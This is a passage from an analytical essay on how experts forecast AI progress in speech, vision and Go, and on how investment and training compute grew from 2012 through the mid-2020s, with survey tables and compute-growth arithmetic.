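The statement covers transcription in general, and in 2016 machines still did badly with noise and unfamiliar accents, so the specialists weren't necessarily wrong by 19 years. Moore and Marxer's 2023 sequel, also titled *Progress and Prospects for Spoken Language Technology*, reports that the median answer in 2021 was still 2030, although only 21 people took part. The clearer change is that by 2021 nobody answered "never" to either statement.

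The evidence for Go is weaker. *AlphaGo* (2016), Google's blog post announcing the victory over Fan Hui, makes the same claim as DeepMind's paper, that experts had expected to wait at least ten more years, but names none of those experts. Another popular quotation comes from Piet Hut, an astrophysicist and Go fan but not an AI researcher, who told *The New York Times* in 1997 that a computer victory might take a hundred years. Smithsonian Magazine's *Google's New AI Can Beat Human Champions at the Game of Go* repeated it in 2016. Journalists choose such quotations after the event because they make a good contrast, so the quotations are poor evidence of what most researchers believed.

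Jonathan Schaeffer, whose group in Alberta wrote the Go program Fuego, is a better witness. IEEE Spectrum's *AIs Have Mastered Chess. Will Go Be Next?* reports that in 2004 he had not expected a computer to beat Go's grand masters in his lifetime, but that by 2014 he found it plausible that this would happen soon. He changed his mind before AlphaGo existed, because of the progress made with random playouts.

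There seems to be no survey on image recognition from before 2012, so the evidence is indirect. Colleagues doubted that Fei-Fei Li's huge dataset would be useful, and researchers at the contest's workshop disagreed about what AlexNet's win meant.

### People who expected it

Some people did predict rapid progress. Feng-hsiung Hsu, one of the designers of Deep Blue, wrote in 2007 that a machine could play Go at world-champion level within ten years. According to Reliable Plant's *Brute-force analysis needed to master complex game*, he expected chips to keep improving at their usual rate, so that within a decade engineers could build a special-purpose computer a million times more powerful than Deep Blue. The program would also search fewer moves, by ruling out large groups of them without examining each one and by reusing conclusions from one line of play in another. His date was almost exactly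 right, but AlphaGo won by a different method, having learned to judge which moves and positions were good. Hiroshi Yamashita came equally close by extending the trend in playing strength, which didn't require knowing how the progress would be made.

Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, made a broader forecast at the end of 2011. His probability distribution for the arrival of human-level AI peaked at 2025 and had a mean of 2028. He also expected, within eight years, an impressive early version with basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all learned rather than programmed. By the end of 2019, separate programs had learned each of these abilities, but no single program had convincingly learned them all. His date for human-level AI has hardly changed. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, he gives even odds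 that by 2028 an artificial agent will handle the mental tasks most people typically do.

Two leading neural-network researchers also say they expected the deep learning revolution. In interviews with VentureBeat in 2022, Geoffrey Hinton said he had always known it would arrive, and Yann LeCun said he had had very little doubt. Interviews held ten years after a success leave out researchers who were just as sure of some other method. Still, Hinton and LeCun had spent decades on an unpopular approach, which is better evidence of their conviction than anything they could say later. Even so, Hinton misjudged the pace. He had thought that good machine translation with neural networks was many more years away, but it made great strides in 2014.

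### What surveys found about AI as a whole

Two larger surveys asked about high-level machine intelligence. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, first published in short form in 2014, Müller and Bostrom (2016) surveyed four groups between November 2012 and May 2013. They defined high-level machine intelligence as a machine that could match an ordinary person in most professions. They asked respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and to name the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that such a machine would exist.

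| Group | Answers | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek association of AI researchers | 26 of about 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

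The dates are medians that leave out everyone who ticked "never", which 4% did for the 50% date and 16.5% for the 90% date. More than 40% of the answers behind the overall figure of 2040 came from people who attend conferences about artificial general intelligence and presumably think the goal is reachable. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and long-standing critic of AI, refused to take part and called the questionnaire biased and a waste of time. To find out whether people like him had stayed away, Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 non-respondents for an answer. Only three responded, too few to draw a conclusion, though their dates were not generally later.

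Another question, about which approaches might contribute most to high-level machine intelligence, is more relevant to the surprise of the 2010s. People could choose several approaches. Cognitive science came first with 48%, while neural networks got 40%, faster hardware 37% and large datasets 36%. Many people answered within weeks of AlexNet's win, which had combined neural networks, faster hardware and a large dataset, yet none of the three got a majority.

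Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) surveyed a more representative sample for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* They wrote to all 1,634 researchers with papers at the two main machine-learning conferences of 2015, and 352 of them (21%) answered in May and June 2016, soon after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. Their definition was stricter, requiring unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave this a 10% chance within nine years and a 50% chance within 45, or by 2061.

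Some respondents were instead asked when machines could do every job better and more cheaply than people. Machines that can do every task can also do every job, so this date should be no later than the one for tasks. But the combined forecast was 122 years, compared with 45 for tasks. Respondents who had studied in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence in 30 years, and those who had studied in North America expected it in 74. Citations and seniority made no noticeable difference.

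The same researchers estimated when AI would reach 32 narrower milestones. They thought AI would take about 8 years to transcribe accented speech in a noisy room as well as a typical person, 34 years to match the best entrants in the Putnam competition (a hard mathematics contest for undergraduates), and 43 years to prove theorems worth publishing in top journals.

Both surveys came after the first breakthroughs, so they can't show what researchers expected before 2012, but they do show how little those breakthroughs changed expectations for AI as a whole. At an Oxford conference in 2011, 35 attendees gave 2050 as their median date for human-level machine intelligence. The most-cited authors, surveyed in 2013, gave the same year, and the machine-learning researchers surveyed in 2016 gave a later one under a stricter definition. Yet 67% of the 2016 respondents said that progress had been faster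 in the second half of their career, while 10% said it had been faster in the first. The median career had lasted six years, so a typical respondent was comparing roughly 2010 to 2013 with 2013 to 2016.

### The case for taking the acceleration seriously

Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Chris Olah, Dario Amodei, and Jacob Steinhardt* contains notes from two discussions in spring 2015 with three young researchers. Amodei worked on speech at Baidu, Steinhardt was a doctoral student at Stanford, and Olah had been in machine learning for just over two years. They explained the recent progress by saying that, with enough data and computing power, supervised learning could solve many tasks people had thought extremely hard. Convolutional networks were over twenty years old, but they had become larger and now ran on graphics processors.

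The notes also list areas where the three hoped for or expected progress in the next five years or so, including translation, speech, text summaries, dialogue, medical diagnosis and self-driving cars. The list has more than twenty entries and no probabilities, so almost any outcome would have matched part of it. Still, it shows that people close to the work thought the method would spread well beyond photographs and phone calls. They also knew that speech recognition was far from solved, as the notes give the best word error rates as 6% to 7% in quiet conditions and around 30% in noise.

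These three became the main technical advisers for a forecast by Open Philanthropy's managing director, Holden Karnofsky. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), he defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He put the chance of it by 2036 at 10% or more.

Karnofsky gave surveys and trend lines little weight and relied mostly on an inventory of unsolved problems. His advisers and three other researchers tried to list the kinds of reasoning that people could do and machines could not. The list was not obviously long, many of the problems seemed to overlap, and none clearly required decades of trial and error. He concluded that deep learning, perhaps with one to three more advances that were similarly general, might be enough for machines to outperform people in many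 fields. He acknowledged that the group might have missed other problems, and that learning without labels might prove very hard and slow overall progress.

Readers could not check much of this, because the conversations were private and the list of problems was unpublished. The advisers were also Karnofsky's friends and early in their careers. His probability was less bold than it sounds, because the machine-learning researchers surveyed that same spring gave a 10% chance of something more demanding within nine years. Karnofsky differed from them mainly in acting on the probability and in asking why expert forecasts might be systematically wrong. Several of his answers are worth testing on the cases of speech, images and games.

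### Caution learned from earlier failures

The simplest explanation is that researchers had seen too many promises fail. Speech specialists had watched their own predicted dates slip for twelve years, and by 2009 they expected the remaining goals to take longer than they had expected in 1997. Vision and machine learning researchers had reason to distrust neural networks, which had already disappointed them once.

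But veterans were not more cautious than newcomers, though they should have been if past failures had caused the caution. The 2009 speech survey found no link between optimism and years spent in the field. In 2016, seniority did not predict when researchers expected high-level machine intelligence either. Hinton and LeCun had lived through more setbacks than most of their critics. Newcomers may have learned caution from their elders without seeing the failures themselves. That would explain why the veterans were no more cautious, but it also makes it hard to test whether past failures caused the caution.

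Researchers' caution was often justified, too. The inventor Ray Kurzweil had predicted that by 2009 people would create most text by speaking. In 2003, speech researchers thought this would take until about 2100, if it ever happened, and they were much closer to the truth.

### Guesses in place of models

Karnofsky thought that survey respondents mostly answered off the cuff, without breaking the question into parts. The gap between 45 and 122 years for nearly the same question supports him, since answers that people had worked out would not depend so much on the wording. The answers in all four speech surveys also cluster at 2050, which looks like a preference for round numbers. A third of those asked in 2016 said they had thought little or very little about when high-level machine intelligence would arrive.

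Careless guessing alone would make forecasts too early about as often as too late, so as many researchers should have been surprised by slow progress as by fast. Something else must have pushed the guesses in one direction, but Karnofsky listed biases in both. For example, people who answer such surveys may be unusually enthusiastic, which would make their dates too early.

People who reasoned more carefully did not always do better. IBM's speech team extrapolated from past trends and was still too cautious, and Rémi Coulom, who knew computer Go as well as anyone, was off by eight years. Extending the long-term trend would have given better dates in both fields, but it was hard to know which stretch of history to extend.

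### Forecasts that held effort constant

Progress depends on how many people work on a problem and how much they can spend, so anyone who extends a past trend without allowing for growth in either will usually forecast too late a date. Karnofsky suspected that survey respondents had made this mistake, citing the rapid growth in attendance at machine-learning conferences and the laboratories that large companies had opened since 2010.

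Go fits this explanation best, because AlphaGo had far more staff and computing power behind it than earlier Go programs. Coulom's forecast of ten years may have been reasonable for a field of hobbyists and small academic groups. The reverse may have happened in speech recognition during the 2000s, after DARPA's programme ended.

Growth in effort does not explain the early breakthroughs, however. The deep speech network of 2011 needed much less data than the best older system, and three people built AlexNet with two graphics processors. An increase in spending that small could not have upset anyone's forecast. Growth in effort helps explain why progress after 2012 kept beating predictions, but the first results surprised researchers before the money arrived.

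### Whether each task needs its own insights

Many of the people Karnofsky talked to assumed that AI would advance through a very large number of specialised discoveries. This was a natural belief in 2009, when speech researchers studied how people produce sounds, vision researchers designed features such as SIFT, and Go programmers looked for a way to score positions. If every task requires its own insights, success at one is little evidence of success at the next, and AI as a whole can only advance slowly.

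Then one basic method, deep learning, improved results in all three fields within five years. This explains the early surprises better than caution or constant effort does. Specialists who believed their problem needed knowledge of speech or vision had no reason to expect much from a general method, particularly one that had worked poorly before. In 2009, 29% of speech researchers thought most systems would always use the hidden Markov model, and 35% thought the same of n-grams, the standard way of predicting a word from the few words before it.

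The method was less general in practice than this suggests, because researchers in each field had to add some insight of their own. Speech systems still relied on the hidden Markov model, image networks on convolution, and AlphaGo on tree search.

If deep learning served every purpose, progress should also have sped up wherever people used it. By early 2017 the records of performance over time showed a clear jump only in speech and image recognition. The best chess programs had been gaining rating points at a fairly steady rate for years, and one jump in 2008 came with faster hardware. Giraffe, a chess program of 2015 that used deep learning, had a rating of 2,412, about as good as the leading programs of the late 1990s. Language looked much the same:

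- On analogy questions from the SAT, an American college entrance test, programs had improved steadily until they matched the average applicant, without any deep learning.
- In a test of choosing the sentence that answers a question, neural networks first appeared in 2014 and were no great advance on the best system of 2013.
- The best program for recognising that two passages mean the same thing used an older mathematical technique.
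- Google's new neural translation system of 2016 scored 0.40 for English to French and 0.26 for English to German on BLEU, a scale from 0 to 1 that measures overlap with a human translation. Good systems in 2012 had scored between 0.25 and 0.45.

This pattern may mean that deep learning suits images and audio but has no special advantage with language or strategy. If so, progress accelerated in only a few fields, and researchers in other fields had no reason to be surprised.

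The evidence for that reading was weak even then. The translation scores come from different texts and languages, and human judges strongly preferred Google's new system to its old one. Researchers had only recently begun using neural networks in several of these fields, so the neural-network results covered too short a period to show a change of pace. Speech recognition would have given the same impression in 2009. The reading held for less than a year in chess, because in December 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero, which extended AlphaGo Zero's method to other games, beat Stockfish, one of the strongest conventional chess programs.

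### Whether the tasks were easier than they looked

Adherents of older traditions in AI, based on logic and probability, think researchers were surprised because they had misjudged the tasks, and that they learned little about intelligence when machines succeeded. Any skill can be described as a function, a rule that turns inputs such as pixels into outputs such as the word "dog". The founders of AI assumed that a program would have to represent knowledge about dogs and reason with it. For photographs and spoken words, however, a function of manageable size does well enough, and researchers can find it with a few million labelled examples. Eagles see better than any machine but cannot build a telescope, so excellent vision need not be a step towards human thought.

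According to the same argument, standards had also dropped, so companies could make money from programs that the field's founders would have counted as failures. Early researchers wanted translations that a government could rely on in a crisis. Today a reader is pleased to get the gist of a foreign web page, and a telephone system that misunderstands a caller can pass the call to a person.

That may well be true of products, but it doesn't explain the benchmark results. Machines did much better on tests that researchers had chosen before anyone knew how to pass them. Switchboard used the same test calls from 2000 to 2017, the ImageNet contest kept its scoring rule, and the rules of Go did not change.

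Go gives some support to the idea of easy tasks. Without search, AlphaGo's policy network, a plain function from positions to moves, was weaker than the Go program Crazy Stone. So a learned function was not enough for every task, at least at the network sizes of 2016.

A more serious problem is that people called these tasks easy only after machines could do them. Before 2011 nobody had a measure of difficulty that rated transcribing telephone conversations, distinguishing 120 breeds of dog and playing professional-level Go as easy. Robert Fortner had firmly rated speech recognition as hard. The explanation would help with forecasting only if it identified in advance which tasks are too complex for a learned function. Its defenders suspected that these mainly involved understanding text and explaining causes. But they admitted that no theory could identify them, and that nothing known at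 the time ruled out good results from neural networks on higher-level tasks.

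## How results drew investment and investment bought results, 2012 to 2018

While researchers argued over what the first results meant, companies began funding more research. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, gave an early account of how results attract investment and investment produces more results. They drafted it with help from people at a 2015 conference on the future of AI, and it became the basis of an open letter with more than 8,000 signatures. They wrote that once a technology leaves the laboratory and becomes economically valuable, "even small improvements in performance are worth large sums of money", so companies invest more in research. They called this a virtuous cycle.

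Results drew investment because the value of an improvement grows with the number of people who use the product, while the cost of finding it does not. Suppose a company's speech recognition system handles a billion queries a day and gets 10% of them wrong. If researchers cut the error rate to 9%, ten million more queries succeed every day. A university group could publish the same improvement, but it would not have a product with that many users.

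The loop has five steps:

1. Researchers get a better result on some task.
2. A company expects to profit from it, or worries that a rival will.
3. The company spends money.
4. The money pays for researchers, chips and training data.
5. The better-equipped team gets a new result, and the loop starts again.

### Companies buy researchers

Days after the AlexNet paper appeared in autumn 2012, the Chinese internet company Baidu offered Hinton, Krizhevsky and Sutskever $12 million for a few years' work. *The Secret Auction That Set Off the Race for AI Supremacy* (Metz, 2021) reports that Hinton realised large companies would pay far more to acquire a business than to hire three academics, so the three founded one. DNNresearch had no products and no plans to make any. In December they auctioned it by email from a casino hotel at Lake Tahoe, where the field's main conference was taking place. The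 bidders were Baidu, Google, Microsoft and the two-year-old DeepMind, and after each bid the others had an hour to add at least $1 million. DeepMind could offer only its own shares and soon dropped out. Hinton stopped the auction at $44 million, with the price still rising, because he wanted to work at Google. The University of Toronto's *Google acquires U of T neural networks company* (2013) announced the sale the following March.

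Baidu's offer of $4 million for each of the three researchers is one of the few public figures for what deep-learning researchers could earn at the time. The auction raised this to almost $15 million each. But the three had just won the ImageNet contest by a wide margin, so these figures are a poor guide to ordinary salaries. Besides offering money, Google asked Hinton whether he would like to run models "100 times bigger than anyone else's", Peter Norvig of Google told MIT Technology Review.

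DeepMind had started in 2010 with about $2.25 million from the investor Peter Thiel and his firm. According to Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023), in *Ego, fear and money*, Google's Larry Page saw its program play Atari games and wanted to buy the company. Demis Hassabis had always told his staff that DeepMind would stay independent, but once the largest technology companies were competing for researchers, he decided he had to sell. Facebook offered the founders more money but refused to ban military use of the technology or to have an independent board oversee it. Google accepted both conditions, offered $650 million and completed the purchase in January 2014.

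Other companies also set up laboratories. Facebook hired Yann LeCun in December 2013 to run its new research centre, and Amazon opened a laboratory with offices in Seattle, Berlin and Bangalore, as the machine-learning blog Marginally Interesting (2014) reported. Baidu, which had lost the auction, built a speech team whose 2015 system, Deep Speech 2, learned from about 12,000 hours of recordings, compared with 309 hours for Microsoft's 2011 network. In late 2015, Elon Musk, an early investor in DeepMind, founded OpenAI as a non-profit laboratory with Sam Altman and several researchers.

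These deals fit the loop only loosely. Russell and his co-authors had in mind technologies that were already worth money, but DNNresearch and DeepMind had nothing to sell, so their buyers were betting on future results. Musk backed OpenAI mostly because he feared what Google might do with AI. But OpenAI soon moved towards commerce. After Musk left in February 2018, it urgently needed new money and turned to Microsoft.

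### A chip for voice search

The best-documented case of the whole loop began with speech recognition at Google. Google's engineers had discussed putting special chips in its data centres since 2006, but always decided against it because the few programs that could use them ran almost for free on spare capacity. Jouppi, Young and colleagues (2017), in *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit*, write that this changed in 2013, when a projection showed that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, Google would have to double its data centres to run its new speech recognisers, which used deep networks.

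Google bought graphics processors to train its networks and started an urgent project to design a chip for running them after training. It wanted ten times the performance of a graphics processor for the same money. Fifteen months later, Google was using the chip, which it called the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU). Each TPU has 65,536 small circuits that multiply inputs by weights and add up the results, working at the same time. They use 8-bit whole numbers, which are less precise than the numbers used in training but usually good enough for a finished network. Multiplying these takes as little as a sixth of the energy. On average, the TPU ran Google's networks 15 to 30 times faster than the other processors in its data centres.

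One of the six networks that Jouppi and colleagues used to test the chip came from AlphaGo, and the version that beat Lee Sedol ran on 48 TPUs. So Google developed the chip to meet the demand it expected from better speech recognition, and the chip then helped produce a result in Go. Chip designers elsewhere had mostly focused on convolutional networks, the type that had won the ImageNet contests. At Google these made up only 5% of the TPUs' work in July 2016, while the LSTM networks common in speech and translation made up 29%.

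Jeff Dean, who headed Google's research, writes in *A Golden Decade of Deep Learning* (2022) that TPUs enabled dramatic improvements in the company's speech, translation and image systems. He gives no figures and is not a neutral source, but the claim is plausible because a company can't offer a more accurate network to millions of users if it is too expensive to run. Nvidia began adapting its graphics processors to deep learning, and venture capital funded chip start-ups such as Graphcore and Cerebras.

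The research community grew as well. Dean counts more than 32 times as many machine-learning preprints in 2018 as in 2009, a doubling about every 22 months. Some of that growth may come from researchers posting more of their papers online. Our World in Data's *Artificial intelligence has advanced despite having few resources dedicated to its development* reports that conferences also became much larger.

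### What the investment totals leave out

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from the university's institute for human-centred AI, gives yearly totals for corporate investment in AI worldwide:

| Year | Investment, in billions of dollars | Growth over previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 14.6 | – |
| 2014 | 19.0 | 31% |
| 2015 | 25.4 | 34% |
| 2016 | 33.8 | 33% |
| 2017 | 53.7 | 59% |
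| 2018 | 79.6 | 48% |

Investment grew about 5.5-fold in five years, doubling roughly every two years. The totals combine mergers and acquisitions, purchases of minority stakes, private investment such as venture capital, and public share offerings. According to Our World in Data's *Global external corporate deals involving AI companies, by type* (2026), they cover only deals involving privately held AI companies. They exclude public funding and companies' spending on their own research, buildings and equipment.

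That is a large omission for this period. Google's purchase of DeepMind counts toward the 2014 total, but the series leaves out the TPU project, LeCun's laboratory at Facebook, the training of AlphaGo, and IBM's and Microsoft's work on Switchboard. It is therefore a better guide to how outside investors felt about AI than to what the leading laboratories spent.

It is also weak evidence about cause. The data start in 2013, so there is no earlier growth rate for comparison. Investment did grow faster in 2017, the year after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, but a few very large deals can shift a single year's total. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) warns that Quid, the firm that compiles the data, keeps adding companies to its database, which sometimes raises the figures for particular years, though the totals for 2013 to 2018 are the same in both editions.

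### How fast training compute grew

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a system, is easier to measure than spending because anyone can estimate it from a published paper. AlexNet trained for about 5.5 days on two graphics processors, each able to perform 1.58 trillion operations a second. Programs rarely use a chip's full capacity, so a common assumption is that they use a third of it. This gives a total of about 5 × 10¹⁷ operations. Calculating the total from the size of the network and the number of images it processed gives almost the same answer.

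OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), an analysis by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, applied these methods to well-known systems that had used a lot of compute for their time. From 2012 on, the compute in the largest training runs doubled every 3.4 months, and AlphaGo Zero used 300,000 times as much as AlexNet. The updated version, OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, contains the estimates behind most of this table:

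| System | Year | Training compute (AlexNet = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, images | 2012 | 1 |
| DQN, Atari games | 2013 | 0.005 |
| VGG, images | 2014 | about 20 |
| Residual network, images | 2015 | 20 |
| Deep Speech 2, speech | 2015 | about 50 |
| Google's neural translation system | 2016 | about 14,000 |
| Neural Architecture Search, network design | 2017 | about 4,000 to 6,000 |
| AlphaGo Zero, Go | 2017 | 300,000 |

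Amodei and Hernandez aimed to be correct within a factor of two or three, which hardly matters when the whole range is this wide.

Such large runs were not possible in 2013, even with enough money. The usual way to use many chips is to give each one different training examples and combine the weight changes they compute. Each added chip helps less than the one before, so until about 2016 there was little point in using more than about a hundred. Researchers then found ways around the limit, such as combining far more examples in each step. Self-play suited large numbers of chips particularly well because thousands of games can run independently.

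Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, studied 123 important systems from 1952 to 2022 and found slower growth than OpenAI had found. In their data, training compute doubled every 21.3 months before 2010 and every 5.7 months afterwards. They also identified a separate group of very large systems, all from large companies, beginning with AlphaGo in late 2015. These used 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as systems on the general trend, and their compute doubled about every ten months.

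### What the doubling times imply about spending

Small differences in doubling time become enormous over a few years:

growth = 2^(months / doubling time)

About 62 months passed between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero. A doubling time of 21.3 months gives 62 / 21.3 = 2.9 doublings over that period, or growth by a factor of about 2^2.9 = 7.5.

| Doubling time | Doublings in 62 months | Growth | Growth beyond the pre-2010 rate |
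|---|---|---|---|
| 21.3 months | 2.9 | 7.5-fold | – |
| 5.7 months | 10.9 | 1,900-fold | 250-fold |
| 3.4 months | 18.2 | 300,000-fold | 40,000-fold |

The rate before 2010 roughly matches Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, so it is a fair guess at what a laboratory with a constant budget would have gained from better chips. On OpenAI's figures, cheaper computing accounts for a factor of about 7.5, and larger budgets, longer training and chips designed for neural networks account for the remaining factor of 40,000. Even if specialised chips gave a further tenfold advantage, Google's target for the TPU, training AlphaGo Zero would have needed about 4,000 times AlexNet's budget.

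Neural Architecture Search, a Google experiment that trained 12,800 networks to find a good design, allows a more direct check because OpenAI lists the hardware. It used 800 graphics processors for 28 days, and each was about 2.7 times as fast as one of AlexNet's. That is 400 times as many chips, working five times as long:

400 × 5.1 × 2.7 ≈ 5,400

Faster chips contributed only the 2.7. The rest, a factor of about 2,000, came from using more chips for longer.

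Estimates in dollars are much less certain. Sevilla and colleagues cite $35 million for AlphaGo Zero and call the figure rough. OpenAI believed in 2018 that the hardware for the largest training runs cost less than $10 million to buy, and that each run's share of that cost was much smaller. These estimates are hard to reconcile, but even a few million dollars is thousands of times the price of AlexNet's two graphics cards.

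Total investment, meanwhile, had grown only about 5.5-fold. Compute could grow much faster because training AlexNet had cost so little by corporate standards that a large company could spend thousands of times as much on a single run without nearing the limits of its budget.

### Why the two studies disagree

The two studies agree fairly well over the same period. When Sevilla and colleagues looked only at systems from AlexNet to AlphaZero, they got a doubling time of 3.7 months, close to OpenAI's 3.4. But their sample was 31 systems that differ widely in size, so the true doubling time could be anywhere from 2.8 to 6.2 months. Over 62 months, growth would be 1,000-fold at the slow end of this range and 4.6 million-fold at the fast end, so a figure as exact as 3.4 months deserves little trust.

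Part of the remaining difference is that the 5.7-month figure averages over twelve years, and growth slowed after 2017. The mix of systems also matters, because OpenAI's trend begins with AlexNet, which had a small budget, and ends with AlphaGo Zero, one of the new very large corporate systems. A line through both makes the jump to corporate budgets look like part of a steady trend. Without the very large systems, the doubling time from AlexNet to AlphaZero is 4.5 months, which gives 14,000-fold growth.

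Sevilla and colleagues prefer to divide the systems into two groups, and they attribute the second to "a drastic departure in funding". They picked out the very large systems by eye before choosing a numerical threshold to separate them, and they admit they are not confident in the distinction. It makes a big difference to forecasts because a company can go from spending thousands on a training run to spending millions only once, and anyone who mistakes that jump for a trend will predict far too much growth. Carey (2018) had already asked, in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, how long anyone could afford to stay on OpenAI's trend line.

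### Whether the money caused the results

The breakthroughs of 2011 and 2012 came before the large spending, so they owed little to the cycle of results and investment. Sevilla and colleagues found that the growth rate of compute changed gradually when deep learning took over, with no sudden jump in compute. OpenAI's 2019 addendum reports that the compute used by learning systems doubled about every two years from 1959 to 2012, and that this rate barely changed through AI's booms and winters. The billions that companies spent on expert systems in the 1980s did not speed up that growth.

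Our World in Data treats AI's progress on small budgets as a reason to expect more progress now that budgets are large. That argument needs further evidence, because progress on little money could also mean that money was never the main obstacle. Google's experience in 2012 suggests this. It used a large distributed computer system to train a network about 100 times bigger than earlier ones on frames from YouTube videos, and some of the network's units learned to respond to faces and cats without any labels. But the result that won vision researchers over to neural networks came from a network trained in Toronto on two gaming graphics cards.

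Consumer markets had largely paid for the hardware and data that neural networks needed, so AI researchers got both at prices that only a mass market could support. Dean wrote an undergraduate thesis in 1990 on training neural networks with many processors at once, and thought that 64 processors might be enough for interesting problems. Neural networks turned out to need about a million times the computing power of 1990. Makers of ordinary computers and video games covered most of that cost. In *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, Hwang (2018) notes that the number of transistors on a chip rose from 37 million in 2000 to 2.3 billion in 2009, and that graphics processors suited neural networks only by chance. The pictures in ImageNet came from the consumer web, where people had uploaded them for their own reasons.

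Progress in image recognition after 2012 also required surprisingly little spending on computing. The residual network that won in 2015 used about 20 times AlexNet's compute. Oxford's VGG network, the runner-up in 2014, trained for 15 days on four graphics processors, which a university could easily afford. These figures cover only the final training run, and laboratories also pay for researchers and many failed attempts. Google and Microsoft won the contests in 2014 and 2015, so the salaries companies paid researchers probably mattered more here than their computing power.

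The case that results drew investment and investment bought results is much stronger for Go. DeepMind's 2013 Atari program, built before Google bought the company, used about 1/200 as much compute as AlexNet. AlphaGo Zero, less than four years later, used roughly 65 million times as much as the Atari program. On a constant budget, with chips improving at the old rate, a laboratory would have needed another 15 doublings, or about 27 years, to afford AlphaGo Zero's training.

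That overstates the delay, because methods improve too. OpenAI's *AI and efficiency* reports that AlphaZero reached AlphaGo Zero's level a year later with an eighth of the compute. That improvement alone removes about five of the 27 years. Researchers without Google's chips would also have looked harder for cheaper methods, but they probably could not have made up the whole difference by 2017.

Even then, some of the most important work was cheap. In June 2017 researchers at Google published the Transformer, the network design behind later language models. They trained it with about 15 times AlexNet's compute, less than the residual network had used two years earlier. It outperformed a leading 2014 system at English-to-French translation while using 61 times less compute. Many universities could have afforded the computing, but by then companies like Google employed many of the people most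 likely to have the idea.

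## Computing power and spending since 2018: predicted limits and what happened

After OpenAI reported in 2018 that training compute was doubling every 3.4 months, several people estimated how long this could continue, and most said only a few more years. They were right that the rate would not last, and it ended before their deadlines. Some also expected cost to hold AI back soon, but that forecast has been much less accurate.

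### How long budgets could keep up

Carey got his deadline from three numbers:

1. Compute in the largest experiments grew tenfold a year, while the price of computing fell tenfold only every 4 to 12 years. The cost of the largest experiment therefore rose tenfold every 1.13 to 1.39 years.
2. AlphaGo Zero had cost roughly $10 million, including trial runs.
3. A company could spend at most $20 billion on one experiment, about the yearly research budget of Amazon or Google. The US government could spend $200 billion, or 1% of national output, as it had at the peak of the Manhattan Project.

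Going from $10 million to $20 billion takes 3.3 tenfold steps:

3.3 × 1.13 = 3.7 years, or 3.3 × 1.39 = 4.6 years

Companies would therefore become unable to pay for the trend between early 2022 and early 2023, and the government a year or so later. If special chips made computing another thousand times cheaper, the trend could run three or four years longer, but no more than about ten years in total. Greg Brockman of OpenAI had just told a congressional committee that he expected five more years of the same growth on existing hardware. Only a government could have paid for the last of those five years, according to Carey's numbers.

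Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser (2022), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), repeated the exercise with cloud prices in a paper also called *AI and Compute*. They measured training in petaflops-days, the work a computer does in a day at 10¹⁵ operations a second. One petaflops-day on Google's chips cost about $450. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, needed about 3,600 petaflops-days, which would cost at least $1.65 million. If compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months, the largest training run would have cost as much as the search for the Higgs boson ($13.25 billion) by May 2023 and as much as US GDP by June 2026. Even if the compute a dollar buys had doubled every two years, the cost would have reached US GDP only eleven months later.

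This arithmetic is sound, but it gives only the latest date the trend could end and cannot predict how fast growth would be afterwards. Carey called his dates upper limits, and Lohn and Musser expected growth to slow rather than stop. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI's inputs, replied in 2022 with *Projecting compute trends*, which estimated that growth would take 8 to 18 years to fall back to the pace of Moore's law.

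### A stall, then fast growth again

The trend had already broken before Lohn and Musser wrote. Lyzhov (2021), in *AI and Compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, added newer systems to OpenAI's chart and found less than one doubling of training compute between 2018 and 2021, compared with about ten in the three years before. GPT-3 had used only about twice as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. Staying on the trend line would have required training a system with about 100 times GPT-3's compute, at a cost of $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion.

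That was far below Carey's ceiling of $20 billion, so the large companies could have afforded it. They stopped following the trend probably because nobody yet had a good reason to spend that much on one system. The stall also fits Sevilla and colleagues' idea of a one-time jump to corporate budgets.

Extrapolating from the stall would also have given a wrong forecast. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 (likely range four- to sixfold), doubling every 5.2 months. The largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, or 1,600 times as many as GPT-3. On Lohn and Musser's trend line, the largest run of mid-2025 would have needed about 1,000 times as many operations as Grok 4.

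The present rate is close to the five-to-six-month doubling time that Sevilla and colleagues found for the years after 2010. The 3.4-month doubling looks like a brief exception to a slower trend that has now lasted about 15 years.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Measured since |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of leading language models | 5-fold | 2020 |
| Cost of training them | 3.5-fold | – |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5-fold | 2024 |
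| Chip performance per dollar | 1.5-fold | 2023 |

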